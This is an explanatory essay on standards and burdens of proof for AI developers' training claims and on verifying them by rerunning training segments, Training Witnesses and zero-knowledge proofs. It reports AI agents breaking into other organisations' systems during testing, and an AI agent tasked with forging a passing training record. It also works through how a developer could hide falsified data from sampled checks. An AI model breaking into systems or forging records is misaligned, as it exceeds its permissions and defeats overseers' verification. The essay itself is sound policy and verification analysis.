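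*Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, another economic analysis, is more favourable to existing law. It argues that the common-law standard may encourage good behaviour efficiently even though it does not minimise mistakes, and that the higher standard in civil-law countries gives more weight to avoiding mistakes for its own sake. This would fit the EU courts' insistence on being firmly convinced before they uphold a cartel fine.

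### How the authorities find their cases

The best threshold also depends on how cases reach the authorities. In Kaplow's basic model, authorities use *monitoring*, which means they watch for violations at a fixed cost. A security guard's wages, for example, are the same whether the guard catches one shoplifter or five. A regulator would be monitoring in this sense if it had a fixed staff reading developers' public statements.

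*Auditing* means inspecting a set share of all activity, as tax authorities and restaurant inspectors do. If a regulator audits one model in ten, doubling the number of models doubles the number of audits. A lower threshold for liability discourages both harmful and benign activity, so the regulator has less to audit. This saving makes a lower threshold more attractive than it would be under monitoring.

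*Investigation* starts with a visible harm, such as a burglary or a polluted river, and looks for whoever caused it. Deterring a harmful act therefore also saves an investigation and removes an occasion for blaming the wrong person. Stricter proof can lead to more wrongful penalties by weakening deterrence. Suppose that 100 leaks of stolen data are each investigated, and that two of the investigations end in a penalty for an innocent developer. If a higher threshold halves the error rate but weakens deterrence enough to allow 300 leaks, there will be three wrongful penalties. Kaplow considers such a result plausible but not certain. He does not conclude that investigators should always need less proof than auditors, because the two methods deal with different situations and different evidence.

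Regulators can't rely on investigation alone to catch false training claims, because many cause no visible harm. Someone may notice a leaked dataset, but a developer that understates its training compute by a third may leave no sign that prompts an inquiry. Regulators will probably need monitoring and audits to find most such cases.

Kaplow treats the *regulation of future conduct* separately. When officials decide whether to license a driver, approve a drug or allow a merger, they directly determine whether the activity goes ahead. The probability that the activity is harmful then matters again, along with the size of the harms and benefits, much as it does when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient after a test. The formula A / (A + R) suits these decisions. In one of Kaplow's examples, a driving examiner should be surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous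 substances than before granting an ordinary licence.

The formula therefore fits the decision about releasing Moyle's model better than the decision about fining Moyle. For the fine, a threshold of 0.5 is only a starting point, and a legislature should also consider how many false claims the threshold would deter and how many honest developers it would discourage. Kaplow points out that more enforcement can also increase deterrence. This costs more public money than lowering the threshold but discourages fewer honest developers for the same amount of deterrence.

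Many decisions both influence earlier behaviour and permit or prohibit an activity. If developers know that release depends on their test records, they will probably keep better ones from the start, and some may abandon projects that they cannot document. In such cases, Kaplow would add the effects on earlier behaviour to the effects of permitting or prohibiting the activity itself.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

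The most obvious objection is that nobody knows these costs. Allen and Stein (2013) argue in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* that Kaplow's proposal is unworkable because the cost of gathering the necessary information is "essentially, infinite". A court would need to know how much harm and benefit a whole class of activities produces, and how people would respond to a different rule.

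Kaplow admits that the facts are hard to obtain and calls the work preliminary. But Kaplow had already given a partial answer in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, arguing that preponderance requires almost the same information, since a court cannot calculate the probability of guilt without knowing how many harmful and benign acts reach it. The main additional fact needed is the size of the harm. This answer works only if courts calculate probabilities. Allen and Stein believe that courts judge relative plausibility instead, which a jury can do without knowing how many developers lie.

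Their objection is much weaker against a regulator that uses the simple formula to decide on a release. The regulator needs only the ratio of how bad the two mistakes are, and a rough estimate may be enough. If experts think false acceptance is anywhere from 4 to 20 times as bad as false rejection, the threshold is between 0.8 and about 0.95, and Moyle's claim, at 0.7, falls short across that whole range. To judge that claim, the regulator only has to decide whether false acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as bad as false rejection. It can't avoid the question by adopting the preponderance standard, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

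People may also disagree about which costs should count. Günther considers only whether the guilty receive the punishment they deserve and the innocent avoid punishment, and deliberately leaves out deterrence. Kaplow treats deterrence as one of the law's main purposes. More data would not settle this disagreement, which is a reason for a legislature to choose the standard openly instead of leaving each official to estimate the costs.

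Allen and Stein's stronger point is that the definitions of legal wrongs already account for some of these harms. For example, the EU's AI Act requires intent or negligence for a fine, so a developer that took reasonable care should not be fined for an error in its data list, even if the error is certain. This reduces the chilling effect without changing the standard of proof.

### Catastrophic harm

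If a false claim about biological weapons could lead to a disaster a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the formula seems to give a threshold of 0.999999. No test record could make a regulator that sure, so evidence would no longer affect the decision.

A is the *expected* harm from accepting a false claim, which is usually far smaller than the worst possible harm. Moyle's model might be harmless even if Moyle skipped its tests, and even a dangerous model might never reach anyone able to use it for an attack. If accepting a false claim has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to the disaster, A is ten times R and the threshold is about 0.91. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, A is a thousand times R and the threshold is above 0.999. The formula still gives a threshold, but it depends on a small probability that experts may be unable to estimate within a factor of a hundred.

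Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 5 and a disaster would do damage worth 100, so a regulator should refuse release if the risk of disaster exceeds 0.05. The regulator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the risk is 0.01 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.2. The risk is more likely than not to be acceptable, but the average risk is 0.086, so the expected damage is 8.6, more than the benefit. In discussing uncertain probabilities, Page shows that minimising expected losses means using the average, and that asking whether the risk is "more likely than not" below the limit tends to be too lax when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit. Page nevertheless thinks the "more likely than not" question may be easier to use in practice.

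A regulator can also make a mistake less harmful. If Moyle first offers the model only through its own servers, Moyle can withdraw it when problems appear. That makes A smaller, so weaker evidence may be enough. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about mistaken commitments. If no evidence could meet the threshold even then, the legislature should ban the activity openly so that developers do not waste money trying to meet it.

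### Small and open developers

A cautious threshold can produce many more false rejections than you might expect from how much worse one mistake is than the other. Page imagines 1,000 cases like that of the anti-nausea drug, in which the court finds the manufacturer liable if the probability of harm is above 0.3. The probability is 0.1 in 300 cases, 0.4 in 500 and 0.8 in 200. The court finds the manufacturer liable in 700 cases, and the drug is expected to be harmless in about 340 of them. It also lets about 30 harmful drugs through. The court therefore rejects about eleven times as many harmless drugs as it lets harmful ones through, although letting a harmful drug through is only 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

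For training claims, these mistakes would probably fall hardest on small developers. A university team may have nobody whose job is to keep records, so its true claim might reach a probability of only 0.7 when a large company's would reach 0.95. Checks also take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. A €500,000 audit is a minor expense for a company with revenue of €1 billion, but it would take half the budget of a €1 million project.

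Kaplow accepts this effect in some cases. If an activity is so dangerous that almost every operator needs an inspection, it may be better for very small operators to stay out, because inspecting them can cost more than their activity is worth. This argument is weaker for openly released models. Kaplow values a chilled act by what the person doing it would have gained, and sets aside how gains and losses are distributed. But most of the benefit of an openly released model goes to the researchers and companies that use it for free, not to its developer. A regulator should count their losses in R, which lowers the threshold.

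Publishing a model's weights can also raise the threshold, because it can't be undone. The possible harm may be small if the model has modest abilities, but if it could help with biological weapons, the harm could easily outweigh the benefits to users. The threshold also depends on what the developer publishes besides the weights. Outsiders can check many of the claims about Apertus with little effort from its makers, but they have much less to examine when a developer releases only the weights.

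Being small does not alone justify holding a developer to a weaker standard of proof. A false claim can do as much harm when a small company makes it, and a large company could move a risky project into a small subsidiary to qualify for the lower threshold. It would be better to make proof cheaper, for example by paying for small developers' audits or publishing a standard format for training records, and to exempt models that could do little harm even if every claim about them were false.

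## Who has to prove the claim

A strict standard of proof protects a developer if the other side has the burden of proof, and hurts the developer if the developer has it. The term "burden of proof" covers two duties, which the American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer distinguished in an 1898 treatise. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence on a point or lose it by default. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decider, and the party who has it loses if the decider is still not sure enough at the end.

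### How one burden can move without the other

The leading American example is the Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). Burdine, a field services coordinator at a state agency, applied for her former supervisor's job. The agency left the job open for six months, gave it to a man from another division, and then dismissed her and two colleagues. She sued for sex discrimination. The agency's director testified that the three had not worked well together.

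In such cases, the employee first has to show that she was qualified for an open position and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The court then presumes discrimination unless the employer answers. The appeals court required the employer to prove its reasons by a preponderance of the evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer only has to produce admissible evidence of a lawful reason. The presumption then disappears. Throughout the case, the employee has the burden of persuading the court that the employer discriminated against her.

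The appeals court had worried that employers would invent lawful reasons. The justices replied that an employer's explanation must be clear and specific, and that employers still have a reason to make it convincing. They added that employees can get documents through discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and from the federal agency that investigates discrimination complaints.

Suppose a publisher shows that Moyle's model can recite long passages from its books. Under a rule like the one in *Burdine*, Moyle would lose unless it produced evidence such as its data list and licences. If it did, the publisher would still have to prove the copying. Moyle's burden would be far lighter than having to prove that it used only licensed data. The rule would help the publisher only if the publisher could check the records behind Moyle's explanation.

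The table shows how the burden and the standard of proof interact in a dispute over Moyle's claim about licensed data. Clear and convincing evidence here means a probability of at least 0.75. The last column assumes that the same party has both burdens.

| Who has to prove what | Standard | The claim is 0.6 likely to be true | Nobody produces any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyle, that the claim is true | Preponderance | Moyle wins | Moyle loses |
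| Moyle, that the claim is true | Clear and convincing | Moyle loses | Moyle loses |
| The publisher, that the claim is false | Preponderance | Moyle wins | Moyle wins |
| The publisher, that the claim is false | Clear and convincing | Moyle wins | Moyle wins |

Under preponderance, the burden of persuasion matters only in an exact tie, so at a probability of 0.6 Moyle wins whoever bears the burden. Under the higher standard, the burden determines the outcome in nearly every case where the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. When there is no evidence, the party with the burden loses under either standard.

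### The case for putting the burden on developers

The usual argument for making developers prove their claims is that they hold the training records, can produce them more easily than anyone else, and are probably hiding bad news if they could prove a claim but stay silent.

The first premise is mostly true, although a cloud company may hold the processor logs and an outside contractor the test results. Developers may also hold the files without having a usable record, as the Apertus team found with its scattered data files. Still, outsiders usually have even less, which is a good reason to give developers the burden of production. It is a weaker reason to give them the burden of persuasion, because both sides can argue about what the records show once developers have handed them over.

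Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, examine the second premise. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production, whereas Kaplow uses the same phrase for the strength of the evidence required. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and it is good enough to settle the question. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable. The other party never presents any, because it would either win without it or damage its own case. A court that wants to keep costs down should therefore give the publisher the burden if

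(probability that Moyle copied) × (publisher's cost of proving it) < (probability that Moyle did not copy) × (Moyle's cost of proving that)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Moyle copied the books, and that proof would cost the publisher €500,000 and Moyle €100,000. The expected cost is €50,000 if the publisher has the burden and €90,000 if Moyle has it. The publisher should have the burden even though its proof costs five times as much, because most developers in Moyle's position are honest and would otherwise have to pay to prove it. The burden should move to Moyle only if the publisher's costs are more than nine times Moyle's.

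Suspicious evidence can move the burden of proof to the defendant. In Hay and Spier's example, 10 per cent of people break the rule and the plaintiff's costs are one and a half times the defendant's. The burden should move if the initial evidence is more than six times as likely when the defendant broke the rule as when the defendant obeyed it. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would probably meet this test, but an unsuccessful operation would not, since careful surgeons have those too. A model's recital of whole chapters of an obscure book might meet it, but knowledge of a few famous lines would not.

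Even with discovery, the developer can produce evidence at lower cost than the plaintiff. Hay and Spier point out that a plaintiff who doesn't trust the defendant's word that a file is irrelevant has to search it. A training dataset can contain trillions of tokens. Hay and Spier give American tax disputes as an example of a better arrangement. When the tax authority claims that someone has underpaid, the taxpayer has to produce the evidence because they have easier access to it. Developers are in a similar position, except that taxpayers know in advance that they must keep records.

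Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, asks which rule best encourages good behaviour and reaches a very different conclusion. Sanchirico finds that if a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party has the burden of proof. Existing law usually follows this pattern. An accident victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant typically has to prove that the victim was careless too. On this view, the publisher should have to prove that Moyle copied its books. Hay and Spier largely set the question aside, because in their model the burden does not affect how carefully people behave if the legal duty is efficient. Sanchirico's finding is a good reason not to shift the burden of persuasion routinely. But an opponent who cannot see the training records may never bring a case,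 and then Moyle has little incentive to behave well.

### What a developer's silence shows

The third premise comes from work that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose five developers have licensed 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of their data, and each can prove its figure for free. If all of them stay silent, a customer will assume the average, 60 per cent, so the top two gain by publishing their figures. The average among the remaining three is then 40 per cent, so the developer with 60 per cent publishes as well, and then the one with 40. Only the developer with 20 per cent stays silent, and the customer can infer from its silence that its figure is the lowest.

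This reasoning can apply under any standard of proof. Hay and Spier imagine a case in which both sides have an undisputed videotape of the event, and the defendant knows they will lose if they stay silent. If the defendant doesn't show the tape, the court can conclude that it is unfavourable to them, whether the standard of proof is 1 per cent certainty or 99 per cent.

How much a developer's silence counts against its claim depends on whether honest developers are able and willing to prove theirs. Suppose Moyle's claim has a 0.7 probability of being true, and a developer whose claim is false always stays silent. If nine out of ten honest developers would produce proof, silence lowers the probability to about 0.19. If only half would, it falls only to about 0.54, and the claim is still more likely true than not.

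Honest developers may stay silent for several reasons. They may have deleted old files to save storage, or they may be protecting trade secrets, since a good mixture of training data is valuable to competitors. Trade secrecy explains silence in public, but it is a poor excuse for refusing to show the records to a judge or regulator who can keep them confidential. A small developer may also find that proof costs more than winning the dispute is worth, a possibility that Hay and Spier exclude by assumption.

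Negative claims are harder to prove. No file can prove that Moyle used nothing outside its data list, so its failure to produce one is not evidence either way. Moyle can still produce the list, its storage logs and its purchase records. It would be reasonable to require these first, then ask the publisher to identify a dataset it suspects Moyle used, and then make Moyle account for that dataset. That way, Moyle would answer a specific accusation instead of having to rule out every unlicensed book.

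### Destroyed and missing records

If a party destroys evidence, a court may draw an *adverse inference* that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. American federal courts used to disagree about whether negligence was enough. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, reports that five federal appeals courts had accepted it in at least some circumstances. Since December 2015, a court can draw this inference about lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. According to Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*, the committee that drafted the change reasoned that careless people lose helpful records as well as harmful ones. Judges can still use milder measures to make up for a careless loss.

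The rule covers only information "that should have been preserved in the anticipation or conduct of litigation" (quoted in Allman, 2024, *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*). A developer may finish a training run years before anyone thinks of suing, and deleting the logs before then would not normally break the rule. The rule also does not apply to logs that the developer never made.

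A dispute over OpenAI's training data shows how hard it is to establish intent. The plaintiffs in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) allege that in the summer of 2022, after consulting its lawyers, the company deleted everything it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate site, including two datasets called Books1 and Books2. Legal Reader reports that the deletion came a year before any copyright suit against OpenAI. The company first said it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, then later argued that attorney-client privilege protected its reasons. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost that protection by changing its position.

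Such a deletion can have an innocent explanation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) points out that another judge had criticised Anthropic for keeping its library of books permanently instead of deleting it. A jury should not assume that the deleted files would have hurt OpenAI's case if the company was clearing out files it no longer needed, but a court could instruct the jury to assume this if OpenAI expected a lawsuit and wanted to keep evidence from the plaintiffs. That is why the two sides are fighting over the lawyers' messages. At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein said that the messages might be confidential after all, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). In March, Wang postponed a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins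 Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to keep specified records from the start of training. A missing record would then be a breach in itself, so nobody would have to guess why it was missing. A developer's silence would also be stronger evidence against it, because fewer honest developers would lack proof. The duty has to come first, since it is unfair to hold missing logs against a developer that had no reason to keep them.

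The penalty for missing records also has to be large enough that developers don't gain by deleting them. If Moyle would pay €1 million for having no data list and €15 million for a false claim about its data, it would be better off deleting an incriminating list. A rebuttable presumption that the missing list would have shown the claim to be false removes this advantage, but still lets a developer that lost its files in a fire explain what happened.

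American courts might reach a similar result without a new statute. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just what is common. In 1932, a court held that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. A court could likewise decide that a careful developer keeps training logs even if many developers don't, but Moyle would learn this only after losing a case.

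### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, combines a duty to disclose evidence with several presumptions. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Suppose a health app built on Moyle's model recommends a dangerous dose and injures a patient. If the patient sues Moyle and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires Moyle to disclose the relevant evidence it has, which could include its safety tests. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require Moyle to present the evidence in a form the patient can understand.

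Under Article 10, the patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if Moyle fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The preamble gives an example of breaking such a rule: a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. Those logs cover the product in use, so the example does not extend to a missing training record.

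Another presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof is excessively difficult for the patient even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. According to the preamble, national courts often require a high degree of probability, so this presumption lowers the patient's standard of proof as well as making Moyle respond. EU lawmakers nevertheless described it as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Moyle can rebut any of the presumptions, but Article 10 does not specify how strong its evidence must be.

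The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A publisher could not use it to sue over copied books. Even in the patient's case, a false training claim would matter only if it helped to show that the product was defective.

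### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed a directive for lawsuits that depend on someone's fault. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out how it would have worked. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act defines mainly by their uses, such as recruitment. If a developer disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. It could then have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, if that was reasonably likely. One possible breach was training a system on data that failed the AI Act's quality criteria.

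The Commission maintained that its proposal did not shift the burden of proof, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022). This was true for a developer that complied with the court's orders, but one that withheld its records would have had to prove that it had taken proper care. The disclosure rules covered a general-purpose model only if it was part of a high-risk system. A study for the European Parliament recommended in 2024 extending the directive to general-purpose systems (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

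The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October. The official reason was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree on it, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had argued that the directive would lead to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). But national laws on fault also differ without it.

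The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But Axel Voss, a member of her political group who led the Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, sees gaps in the law, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

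### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

Some advocates of AI safety want to require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. They object to a system in which everyone assumes that a model is safe unless outside testers find a danger. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that testers would find the danger only half the time. If they find nothing, there is still an 11 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Under the advocates' proposal, the developer would have to reduce that doubt, and a government body would review its evidence.

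Critics reply that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like, so requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would in practice ban new models. They also worry that strict rules would hold back careful developers while less careful ones went ahead elsewhere, and that companies would design models to pass whatever test the regulator chose. Some would prefer a "burden of evidence", close to a burden of production, under which a developer has to present serious evidence of safety but not conclusive proof. Advocates answer that developers should have to invent better tests, and that regulators should err on the side of caution until they do.

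Kierans and colleagues propose thorough documentation of safety decisions, which they argue would also reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. They point out that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have not stifled innovation. The comparison is encouraging, but aviation regulators have had decades to learn which records matter.

The critics' main objection, that a developer may have no way to prove its model is safe, is much weaker against a duty to prove training claims. "This model is safe" is partly a prediction about what people will do with the model, while "We tested in March whether this version would help with biological weapons" describes the developer's own past work. A developer that kept records of that work can produce them, even if experts disagree about whether the model is safe.

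## What verification means and how it can be done

The *detection probability* of a verification check is the chance that it rejects a false claim, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it rejects a true one. Both matter, because a check that rejected every claim would have a detection probability of 100 per cent but be useless.

Suppose an inspector's method catches 95 per cent of false claims and wrongly fails 2 per cent of true ones. A pass is then 19.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (98 divided by 5). How sure the regulator should be after a pass also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If Moyle's claim started at a probability of 0.7, a pass raises it to 0.98. If it started at 0.2, perhaps because Moyle had misled regulators before, the same pass raises it only to 0.83. That meets the preponderance standard, and the clear and convincing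 standard if that means 0.75, but not the 0.9 that the regulator wanted before letting Moyle publish its weights. The regulator therefore has to set the standard of proof separately from choosing the check.

Failed checks need a standard too. Suppose 1,000 developers make a claim and ten of the claims are false. The inspector catches nine or ten of the false claims but also fails about 20 of the 990 true ones. Only about a third of the claims that fail are false, so a failed check alone would not justify a fine even under preponderance. Cankaya discusses the same problem for a treaty between rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya wants the parties to study typical false alarms in advance and to agree on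 stages of further disclosure that end by establishing the cause. A failed check on a training claim could similarly give the developer the burden of producing an explanation.

### How much cheating a check should catch

A detection probability means little unless it is stated with the size of the falsehood, because large falsehoods are easier to detect than small ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, states both. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA's detection probability is the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb.

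In a store of 1,000 sealed containers, a thief might have to empty ten to get enough material for a bomb. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss all ten is about (1 − n/1,000)^10. They have to open 259 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. (The IAEA uses an approximation of this kind, and the exact calculation never reduces the number of items to inspect by more than three in the cases that matter for safeguards.) If only one container had been emptied, the inspectors would have just a 26 per cent chance of finding it, but one container doesn't hold enough material for a bomb.

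Arms-control specialists call this *adequate* verification, as opposed to *complete* verification, which would catch every violation. In Cankaya's version, evasion should be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". Sampling can provide only adequate verification. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) advises that inspecting a sample never proves a pest is absent, only that infestation is below a stated level with a stated confidence. The usual confidence is 99 per cent for plants meant for planting, but between 80 and 95 per cent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. The higher level makes sense if a pest on a living plant is more likely to spread.

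Deciding what counts as consequential is harder for some training claims than for others. A developer that understates its computing by 1 per cent has probably gained little. Ten pirated books among millions make no difference to a model's abilities, but they matter to their authors. A law that required developers to verify that they used "only licensed data", without setting a minimum size for violations, would require complete verification.

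### The arithmetic of rerunning parts of a training run

An inspector can divide a training run into segments, each lasting from one saved model state to the next. To rerun a segment, the inspector loads the state saved at its start, feeds in the recorded data using the recorded code and settings, and compares the result with the state saved at its end. If Moyle secretly used other data, the two states should differ.

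If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k random segments are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of picking at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

A 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 300 reruns when f is 1 per cent and about 3,000 when f is 0.1 per cent.

| Share of segments that are false | Reruns for a 50% chance of detection | Reruns for 95% | Reruns for 99% |
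|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run, so checking takes a smaller share of the original computing as runs grow. Three hundred reruns use 3 per cent of that computing for a run of 10,000 segments and 0.3 per cent for a run of 100,000.

However, the cheat chooses f. Suppose Moyle adds 5,000 pirated books, or about 500 million tokens, to a run of 15 trillion tokens with 10,000 segments. Each segment covers 1.5 billion tokens, so Moyle can put all the books into one of them, and rerunning 300 random segments then has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Shorter segments raise that chance considerably. If every segment is a single update of 10 million tokens, the books take up at least 50 of the 1.5 million updates. Rerunning a random 3 per cent of the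 updates takes about as much computing as before but has a 78 per cent chance of catching Moyle. However, saving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model after every update would take about 210,000 terabytes of storage.

The inspector must choose the segments only after Moyle can no longer change its records. Moyle can guarantee this by first giving the inspector a *hash* of each saved state and each batch of data. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same number. Moyle keeps the files, but if it later replaces one, the new file's hash will not match.

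False alarms also become more likely with more reruns. Graphics processors split long additions among many units, which may finish in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different answers. If an honestly reported segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not matching for this reason, an honest developer has a 26 per cent chance of at least one mismatch in 300 reruns, and 95 per cent in 3,000. Engineers can make the processors repeat their work exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, though some ways of dividing a larger model among processors would slow training much more.

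A much lower detection probability may be enough to deter cheating for money, since the expected penalty only has to exceed the gain. If Moyle would gain €2 million from a falsehood that affects 1 per cent of its segments, and would certainly pay €15 million if caught, 15 reruns are enough. They have a 14 per cent chance of catching the falsehood, so the expected fine is €2.1 million. A regulator deciding whether to allow an irreversible release needs the higher numbers in the table, because a fine would not undo the harm.

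### From proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, *proof-of-learning*, in 2021. The trainer keeps saved states and a list of the data used between them, and a checker reruns some of the steps. Because of the rounding differences, the checker has to accept results that are close but not identical. Other researchers soon forged records that stayed within this tolerance without repeating the original training. Later analyses also considered trainers who keep partial logs or pick favourable saved states, according to Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They conclude that trainers should commit to their data and procedure before training starts.

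In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described a way to check single updates without storing every state. A recording program runs alongside the training software and works as follows:

1. Before each update, it computes fingerprints of the model's weights, of the batch of data, and of the optimiser state (the running figures that the software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight).
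2. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and the new optimiser state. It adds all the fingerprints to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can later alter an entry unnoticed.
3. A random draw then decides whether to replay the update. In the main experiments this happened for one update in 100.
4. In a replay, the program runs the declared update again from the same starting point. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

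The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashing the results. A secret edit would have to alter many weights at once to leave these results unchanged. An outsider who later receives the finished model can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the chain. The chain also contains a hash of every short stretch of training text, so a publisher could test whether a passage from one of its books is in the data, and Moyle could show that a passage is absent.

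Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two processors, the method made each update take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They then simulated cheating by replacing, adding or removing training sequences. They plot the rejection rates without listing them, but describe rejection as near-certain for any amount of tampering that could meaningfully poison a model, even with only 1 per cent of updates replayed. An earlier statistical method, which relies on models briefly memorising the data they were just trained on, could not reliably detect added data. Random changes to the weights of a 100-million-parameter model also led to near-certain rejection. When they tried to alter a finished model's responses to chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same, every change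 large enough to matter was detected. Honest records should always pass, because the replay repeats the same calculation exactly.

These are good results, but "near-certain" depends on how many updates are false. When the program replays 1 per cent of updates, it has about a 95 per cent chance of replaying at least one of 300 false updates, but only a 39 per cent chance if Moyle fits its 5,000 books into 50 updates. Replaying 6 per cent would raise this to 95 per cent but take more computation. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the experiments suggest. Suppose a cheat found a change to 100 of 2 billion weights that left the fingerprint and the optimiser state intact. Even if the program replayed that update, its check of one random weight would have only about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding the change. The experiments suggest that such a small change may be harmless,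 but they do not prove it for larger models.

The most doubtful assumption is that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. This protection may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have set up. A large company with billions at stake would try much harder to break the program, and if it succeeded, the regulator would again be relying on the company's word. An independent operator or special chips could reduce this risk.

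### Cryptographic proofs that hide the data

Reruns normally require someone else to handle the developer's data and weights. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* avoids this. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a proof that lets a developer show it trained a model correctly on a dataset it has committed to, without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

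A verifier can check a calculation without redoing it. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, the verifier picks a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes only three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proofs of training apply related tests to every operation in an update. The developer first commits to its data and weights with hashes or similar fingerprints, then rewrites the update as equations between whole numbers, and then answers random challenges about them, with cryptography hiding the numbers themselves.

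Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Akgül and colleagues built a proof system for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model by training a small set of extra parameters. The developer commits in advance to a list of data sources, their licences and quotas for how much to use from each. Each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The system combines these proofs into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under 0.2 seconds. It uses simplified arithmetic, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent on the usual measure.

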